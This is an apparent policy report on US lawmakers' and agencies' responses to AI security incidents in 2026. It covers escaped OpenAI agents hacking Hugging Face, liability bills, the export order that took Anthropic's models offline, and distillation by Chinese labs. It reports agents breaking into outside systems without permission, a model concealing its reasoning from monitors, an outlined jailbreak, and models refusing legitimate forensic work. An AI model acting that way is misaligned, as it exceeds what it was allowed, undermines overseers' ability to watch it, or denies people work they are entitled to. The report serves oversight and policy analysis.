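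OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred Casar to a conference presentation, its own blog post, the METR and Redwood assessment, and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, a software company. It did not release the logs. Casar responded with a list of nine matters that OpenAI had left open, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the data and credentials they took, and whether the company had told law enforcement. In a footnote, OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but had not described or counted them. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September. Anthropic, which had received a similar request about its own security lapses, also answered only in part, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

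OpenAI had a reasonable case for withholding some of the logs, because they record how agents broke into real systems and publishing them in full could help criminals do the same. The company had less excuse for not saying how many incidents there were or whether it had contacted the police.

Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on the same day as Hawley and asked seven questions, with answers due on 24 September. He accused the company of restricting the independent audit, citing a *New York Times* report that it had allowed access to data from only one week. METR gave a milder account, in which OpenAI twice invited the researchers back, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected the committee's recommendations.

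Blumenthal's most original questions concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on 3 September. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than its predecessors and showed signs of concealing its thinking when aware of being watched. Blumenthal asked whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would make oversight harder. These designs let a model do more of its reasoning internally and less in written text. METR had relied on that text to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, so investigators of a similar incident with Astra might learn what the agents had done but not why.

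Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, instead called on Altman on 10 September to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The agencies have engineers who can read technical records, and they can keep dangerous details secret, but they would also decide how much to tell Congress.

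| Lawmaker | Request | Deadline | Known response by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar and 28 other House Democrats | 23 questions; publication of the logs | 24 August, then 15 September | Partial reply on 31 August, without the logs |
| Hawley | 16 questions; internal records | 1 October | Press statement; no published reply |
| Blumenthal | Seven questions | 24 September | No published reply |
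| Van Hollen | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately | Press statement |

### The hearing of 30 September

The day before his deadline, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators therefore could not ask OpenAI at the hearing who had seen the alerts or why the tests had continued.

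The witnesses included Chris Painter, METR's president, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. Painter testified that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they work too fast for people to supervise in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Painter wanted the government and the companies to tell the public more about what the models can do, how well the safeguards work, and when agents misbehave. Ohm said existing laws might already provide some ways to hold developers responsible.

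Hawley was more interested in liability. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he compared agents to other products and said that a company should pay if it recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. He said he did not know whether AI threatened human existence, but he objected to executives who warned of the danger while avoiding responsibility for it. He also rejected their request for an antitrust exemption, saying "no, no, no". His opposition hurts the chances of the bill by Schiff and Banks, because he sits on the Judiciary Committee, which has to approve it.

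*Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that several senators from both parties supported civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Blumenthal dismissed the safety pledge that the White House had called "morally binding" because a company could stop feeling bound by it. Andy Kim said that voluntary measures would not protect critical infrastructure. Two Republicans, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, put more weight on competition with China. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

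### Who would be liable under the Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley summarized the principle he wanted as "If you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, this describes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. The following week, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is narrower than that principle.

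MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill's separate rules for developers and operators. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Courts would have to decide whose recklessness counts, because a program has no state of mind in law. Hawley was clearer before the bill appeared, when he spoke of users who deploy an agent recklessly. The US and state attorneys general could also sue to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offences.

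The bill addresses a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which mostly applies to intentional break-ins. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face, but under the bill a prosecutor would not have to prove that intent. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. However, a court could not convict the company under the bill for the July attack, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

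On 13 October, a panel organised by the Congressional Internet Caucus discussed some alternatives that existing law offers: suits for negligence or defective products, and the FTC's power over unfair business practices. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that the speakers expected difficulty where several parties had modified an open-weight model or where nobody had intended the harm. They also considered compulsory insurance against catastrophes, modelled on the law for nuclear accidents.

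A California court may provide an early test. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. It is not seeking damages, but wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

*Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site RedState, compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works when a customer orders an agent to steal, although even then a developer that took reasonable precautions would not be liable. It does not fit the July attack, because OpenAI built the agents and ran the test itself, and no third party misused them.

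The Hawley–Murphy bill, as announced, relies on the threat of punishment, which could also make it harder to achieve what Painter asked for. OpenAI let three outsiders read its agents' reasoning and publish much of what they learned. If those findings could send an executive to prison, its lawyers would probably advise against inviting them again. METR already worried about discouraging companies under the existing law. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring companies to report serious incidents and accept independent audits, so that openness no longer depended on their goodwill. Blumenthal's letter promotes his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act for much the same reason.

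### Whether the investigation is a gesture

Mother Jones called the investigation a "mild concession" to public opposition to the AI industry. It predicted that OpenAI would probably not comply, because the company had answered Casar late and incompletely. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but as far as outsiders can tell, the prediction has held up. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) was more favorable, but called the probe "only a start".

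There is a fairly strong case that the investigation was a gesture. Altman did not attend the hearing, and two months after the deadline there was no published reply and no public sign of a Senate subpoena. Hawley would probably have needed the consent of his subcommittee's ranking Democrat to issue one, but he had a good chance of getting it because Democrats on the panel also wanted tougher action. OpenAI also said on the day of his letter that it wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements, so he could easily have argued that it should start by answering his questions.

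Other authorities did issue subpoenas. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI on 1 October, the day its answers to Hawley were due, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The FTC followed in mid-October with civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic, as PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports. Hawley can claim little credit for either, because Bonta had announced his own formal investigation in September, and Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

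Hawley's clearest results are the hearing and the bill. Neither seems to have depended on anything his investigation uncovered, because the facts he used came from reports that OpenAI and METR had already published. The investigation has produced no public findings about what OpenAI knew. It has achieved more politically. A Republican chairman argued for criminal liability while President Trump was rejecting new AI rules, and he found a Democratic co-sponsor within about a week. But Congress has a poor record of finishing such work. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, and according to ABC News, Congress did little to follow up.

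In early January the bill expires and Hawley loses his chairmanship to the incoming Democratic majority. Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, may then be better placed to get answers. If he becomes the subcommittee's chairman and its rules stay the same, he could subpoena OpenAI without any Republican's consent.

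## Senators and the power to restrict a model's release

Hawley and Murphy's bill would punish a developer after its AI agent had done damage. Other senators argued in the autumn of 2026 over who may keep a dangerous model from customers. The Trump administration had raised the question in June, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models everywhere. In August, five Democratic senators complained that nobody could tell what rules the government was applying. By September, the majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a law that would let the government block unsafe models, but the senators had not agreed on one by 4 December.

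### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, telling it to obtain an individual licence before exporting its Mythos or Fable models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" (*Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, Bloomberg report carried by News Times, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

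The government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to do this to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Some news reports describe the ban on foreign nationals, and others describe the worldwide shutdown.

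Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. Just Security first thought that Lutnick had relied on a power over weapons of mass destruction. When Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, it showed that he had relied on two other provisions, which HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is section 744.22(b) of the department's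 regulations, which deals with technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The 2018 act provides for several departments to identify emerging technologies together, so a court might have disagreed with him. But Anthropic would have had trouble getting a court to consider the point, because the act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency.

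It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. A customer abroad sends a prompt and gets text back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. A Harvard Law Review essay said it was unsettled whether the provider has then exported anything. If the department now considers this an export, contrary to the practice CNAS described, it could require a licence before an American developer answers a listed Chinese laboratory's prompts. That would close one of the gaps in the existing sanctions against copiers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warned that the step had left cloud and AI companies unsure what the rules cover.

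Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get around the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The company said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that unlocked its hacking abilities in general.

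The government has not published its own account, so outsiders have only that of Anthropic, the company that lost its products. If Anthropic's description is right, the order set a standard that no developer could meet, because every current model has narrow jailbreaks of this kind. But in his next letter, on 26 June, Lutnick implied that there had been something to fix. He wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government "to address risks" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026).

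Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The promise about future models may matter more than the shutdown did, because it gives officials a say over products that no law requires Anthropic to show them.

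### A voluntary review and a request to OpenAI

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a much less restrictive policy. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. Under the text published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose.

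The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may happen well before the public launch. The tests cover only hacking, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also has no provision for cases where officials find something alarming and the developer still wants to release the model.

Section 3(c) of the president's order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Lutnick then imposed a licence requirement. This did not formally contradict the order, because the president had only declined to create a new power, and Lutnick used one that Congress had granted in 2018. Still, a developer who read section 3(c) in early June would have had little reason to expect a licence requirement by the end of the following week.

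OpenAI's restriction was less formal. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited public access to its new model GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Officials had asked the company to give the model only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight and may not have felt free to refuse.

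### The letter of 3 August

On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce and to three White House officials, asking the administration to explain its oversight of AI. Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, signed the letter with Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Kelly of Arizona and Chris Coons of Delaware. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, reproduces the letter and its nine questions.

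The senators asked what standards determine whether a model is risky enough to restrict, which laws the administration would use, and which agencies and officials decide. They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a repairable flaw from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk, and whether they would treat developers of similar models alike. They also asked whether a company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and an appeal. Anthropic received none of these before it had to act in June.

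The senators' most pointed question was about changes to a model that officials request "formally or informally" while the company faces an export control. They asked what legal authority officials have to make such requests and how the government records them. If a company gives in to a request made in a private phone call, there may be no document for Congress to demand or a court to review. The senators' other questions were about a role for independent experts, protecting American and allied customers from sudden interruptions, and whether the policy was helping Chinese developers.

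The senators worried most that customers would switch to Chinese models as a precaution against losing access to American ones, and would then depend on systems that might carry Chinese censorship or make espionage easier. A bank that builds a product on a closed American model now has to plan for the possibility that the government will withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the bank has already downloaded, and many of the leading ones are Chinese.

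The senators' reasoning is sound, but they offered little evidence that customers were leaving. They wrote that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the June order. Investors may have expected the laboratory to gain customers, but a share price does not show that it gained any. The senators also wrote that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models refused the forensic work. That example mainly shows a drawback of cautious safeguards. It supports the senators only if companies make their models refuse more because they fear the government, which is plausible, but the senators did not demonstrate it. Anthropic had acknowledged in June that many users already found Fable's safeguards too broad.

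The five accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns. They faulted it for being passive about OpenAI's escaped agents and heavy-handed with Anthropic, and concluded that a predictable process "requires a statutory framework". They did not say what test the statute should contain.

The five senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, but as members of the minority they could not compel a reply. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reported that none of the offices they had written to immediately responded to a request for comment. In the same week, MeriTalk relayed an Axios report that the White House had finished its voluntary framework on time. The administration had not disclosed what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start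 using it.

### What Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed

Thune, the Republican majority leader from South Dakota, was already negotiating a statute with Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz had scheduled a committee vote before the August recess but cancelled it to concentrate on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The three never published a text. The reported terms come from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters anonymously, so they show what was under discussion in mid-September and may have changed since.

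The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, a legal obligation called a duty of care. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that they would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported additional terms that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking such steps and send government auditors to test its products.

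If a company's own tests showed that its next model could guide a trained chemist through a difficult step in making a nerve agent, the company might filter such requests, sell the model only to verified laboratories, or delay the release and retrain it. The law would not prescribe any of these. The secretary could ask for the test results and the reasons for the company's choice, then have government specialists try to bypass any filter. If they succeeded easily, the company would have trouble showing that its precautions were reasonable.

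A general duty adapts to new dangers better than a list of required safeguards, which might be outdated before it took effect. But companies would not know what the duty required until an official or a judge told them, and Reuters could not find out what the negotiators meant by "reasonable". It was also unclear which risks the duty would cover. Cruz wrote of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which would leave out an agent that hacks into other companies. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of the greatest risks that models pose.

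The negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models, and companies to be able to contest the decision in federal court. They had not settled how strong the government's power should be, and a lot depends on who has to go to court first. If the secretary can block a model and leave the company to sue, a mistaken order keeps the model off the market while the case proceeds, and the company may give in before a judge rules, much as Anthropic negotiated in June. If the secretary must first persuade a judge, the company can sell the model until the judge blocks it. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, sometimes hours, so a dangerous model need not stay on sale for months, but the judge would have to weigh secret technical evidence very quickly.

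Part of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Companies prefer one national rule to different rules in each state. The objection is that the federal duty would depend on the commerce secretary, who might never demand proof from anyone. Under a president who opposes AI regulation, the bill could then remove the state rules without putting much in their place.

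On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies raised a similar objection in a letter to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, along with binding standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. A duty of care does not meet the request for government-written standards, because the company chooses its own precautions and the government only judges whether they were reasonable.

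According to Stan, the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Government testers can see classified intelligence and don't depend on the developer for contracts, but the Commerce Department would need enough of them to keep up with several companies that release models every few months.

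The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that Cruz and Klobuchar had ruled out committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### Cantwell, Hawley and Blumenthal, and Sanders

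Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had taken some part in those talks. She published her own framework for catastrophic risks on 7 October, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). The framework would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, including loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failed safeguards and unsafe "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design more capable ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes these duties but no power to block a release. Officials would learn about dangers that companies now disclose voluntarily, but they would need another law to act on them.

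Hawley and Blumenthal had gone further a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department, which already does classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request, and any that deployed one of the most advanced systems without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so the department could find a model dangerous and still have no clear power to block its release if the developer had cooperated fully. Officials would use the results to draft a permanent system for Congress to consider. The programme would also create a new target for spies, because one department might hold copies of several companies' weights.

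Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants to prohibit the most powerful systems. In September he and Greg Casar, the House Democrat who had questioned OpenAI, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down.

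How many models the pause would cover depends on whether a system must have all of these abilities or only one. If one is enough, the pause could cover models that companies have already built, since OpenAI's agents got into secured systems in July. Requiring all of them might leave every model uncovered until it was too late for the pause to be useful. Sanders argues that nobody should build a technology that many experts think people cannot control. His critics can answer that an American ban would not bind Chinese laboratories, and that a pause lasting until Congress creates an agency has no certain end.

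The table compares these measures with a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft.

| Measure | Who decides | On what test | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order under export law | Commerce Department | Risk that an adversary's military uses the technology for intelligence | Very limited court review |
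| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director decides which models qualify; the developer decides whether to take part | Secret tests of hacking ability | None needed, because the developer can decline |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | The federal government, with powers still under discussion | Whether the model is unsafe; whether the developer took reasonable steps | Federal court |
| Cantwell's framework | The developer reports; no blocking power described | Whether a serious incident has happened | None described |
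| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Whether the developer took part in the testing | Ordinary court challenge |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, through the ban itself | Whether the system meets the definition of superintelligence | A developer could dispute the definition in court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The government needs the judge's order first |

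Anthropic's draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Its test also requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. By Anthropic's own account of the jailbreak, the June order would easily have failed this test. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. But the draft covers foreseeable harm, so the government could act before a disaster if it persuaded a judge that one was likely. That would be difficult, because a rare but enormous danger is hard to prove in advance.

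A power to restrict releases would also not address the danger from unreleased models. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the July attack, so an order against its release would have changed nothing. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its deployment, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Cantwell's reporting duty would help here, since the government cannot suspend a model it does not know about.

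### The president's objection and the next Congress

On 14 September, Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without losing the race with China. Trump said the same day that existing law gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

The June order partly supports his view, because the Commerce Department needed no new law to take two models off the market within hours. But the order worked by restricting foreigners' access, so a company that could verify its customers might keep selling the same model to Americans. An export order also does little about an agent that escapes its controls during a company's own test. The existing power has little accountability, because the secretary can act in secret, immediately and with almost no court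 review. This is convenient for the government, and it explains why both Anthropic and the five Democrats asked for a statute.

The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 seats in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto if every member voted. A bill that Trump opposes therefore needs substantial Republican support, and Cruz is one of the obvious people to bring it. In November he said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

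Cantwell would normally take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz in January. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, would prefer a new select committee on AI, which Cruz said "makes no sense". Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not taken a position. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes.

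In early December, senators still disagreed about the main points. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" among the leading ideas, but reports no clear consensus on which a final bill might include. Lawmakers also had not agreed on whether to override state laws. Until they agree, the Commerce Department can send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

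## The White House memorandum, the defence bill and what became policy

By 4 December 2026, none of the senators' bills on copying, threat sharing, rogue agents or model releases had become law. The measures that had taken effect came from the executive branch. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April, the president ordered agencies to help protect AI companies in June, and the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres in November. Congress was closest to passing three bills on chips, which negotiators had agreed to attach to the defence bill.

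### What the White House promised

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal department heads a memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to Asia Times, he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts that helped the copiers avoid detection, and jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information.

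Kratsios acknowledged that the copies do not match the originals' full performance. He complained that they do about as well on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that copiers can strip out a model's security protocols. Copiers can also remove the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", he wrote in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

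He made four commitments on the government's behalf, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises:

- to tell American AI companies who is copying their models and how;
- to help the companies coordinate their defences;
- to work with industry on best practices for detecting and countering large-scale distillation;
- to explore ways of holding foreign copiers accountable.

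Kratsios named no companies, Defense One noted, and he announced no penalties. A promise to "explore" measures can be kept without punishing anyone.

### Whether Congress prompted the memorandum

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI accuses DeepSeek in a memo to the House China committee |
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| 15 April | Huizenga and Moolenaar introduce the House bill on model theft |
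| 22 April | House Foreign Affairs approves that bill; Senate Judiciary holds its hearing on Chinese theft |
| 23 April | Kratsios issues NSTM-4 |
| 24 April | The State Department reportedly tells diplomats to warn other governments about the three laboratories |
| 29 April | Grassley and Banks write to nine AI companies |
| 14 May | Planned date of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping |

The Senate probably had little to do with the White House memorandum. The Judiciary Committee held its hearing only a day earlier, which is hardly enough time to write a memorandum to every department, and Grassley and Banks did not send their letters until the following week.

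The House is more likely than the Senate to have influenced the memorandum. Its bill was introduced eight days before Kratsios signed, and White House staff would have known that a committee vote was coming. They may have wanted to publish their own position first, but no official has said so, and the reasons Kratsios gave concern the copying itself.

A simpler explanation is that the companies prompted both the bill and the memorandum. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China, according to ASIS International. Kratsios's description of proxy accounts also closely resembles what the two companies had published in February, which the White House could read without relying on Congress.

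The coming summit may explain why Kratsios named nobody. O'Brien of the Associated Press cited one expert who thought Trump might not want to upset Xi before visiting Beijing. The State Department did name the three laboratories in its instructions to diplomats, and it sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security.

### What agencies did next

Officials have done the most on the first commitment. The September advisory identified six Chinese companies and described how they disguised their requests, which is also the closest the government has come to publishing best practices. The advisory was public, so both small developers and the copiers could use it.

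In early June, the president added a more private channel between the government and AI companies. His order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mainly directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. One paragraph gives the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The agencies may share intelligence, run joint exercises, help vet staff and improve data centre security.

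Intelligence sharing and staff vetting had both come up at the Judiciary Committee's April hearing. Grassley and Banks had asked the nine companies what help they needed, with answers due on 26 May, shortly before Trump signed the order. The replies could have influenced the order, but nothing public connects the two, and the companies could have told the White House directly what they needed. The deadline for the partnerships passed in early October. The order does not require agencies to report publicly on them, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies joined or what they received.

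The government has moved more slowly on coordination between companies. The Justice Department was still considering antitrust guidance in September, five months after Kratsios promised to help.

Commerce Department officials raised the copying again in July at meetings in Chengdu, where they told Chinese regulators that collecting answers from American models might in some cases be intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitment. That offer commits Beijing to very little, since American lawyers disagree about whether copying a model through its answers steals anything the law protects.

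Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to theft. In 2025, a committee of several departments had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list, as The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of trying to obtain chips through shell companies. The Commerce Department held back the listings to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

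So officials kept DeepSeek off the list for trade policy reasons, although they had the legal power to add it. The BLADE Act would take much of that decision away from them. The memorandum did not change the policy. By mid-October, the department had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

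On 23 November, the department made its first additions in 13 months, listing seven companies in Southeast Asia because they might divert advanced chips. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) says that one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in June of copying Claude. Even if Apex does belong to Alibaba, the department did not list it for copying.

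### Why chip controls bear on copying

A developer first pretrains a model, which builds its basic abilities and takes an enormous amount of computing power. It then refines the model in post-training, which takes less. Another model's answers are most useful in post-training, where they can save a laboratory some of the trial and error that would otherwise require chips. Copying is therefore more attractive under chip controls, and it makes those controls less effective.

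Chip controls also limit what a laboratory can do with copied answers. The student models that gained most in the 2025 experiments were already strong, and a laboratory needs chips to pretrain a strong model.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, makes a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects defences against distillation to slow the smaller updates that Chinese laboratories release between major models, and limits on computing to affect the major models themselves. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in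 its Kimi K3 model and attributes them to design changes.

Chinese laboratories had been able to use restricted chips legally by renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some operators that already provide this service must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will decide case by case.

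The rule may hurt the companies accused of copying more than any measure the government has taken against copying. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other Chinese developers on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese hardware, which gives them more of an alternative. The rule applies whether or not a laboratory has copied a model, so one that stops copying is still covered.

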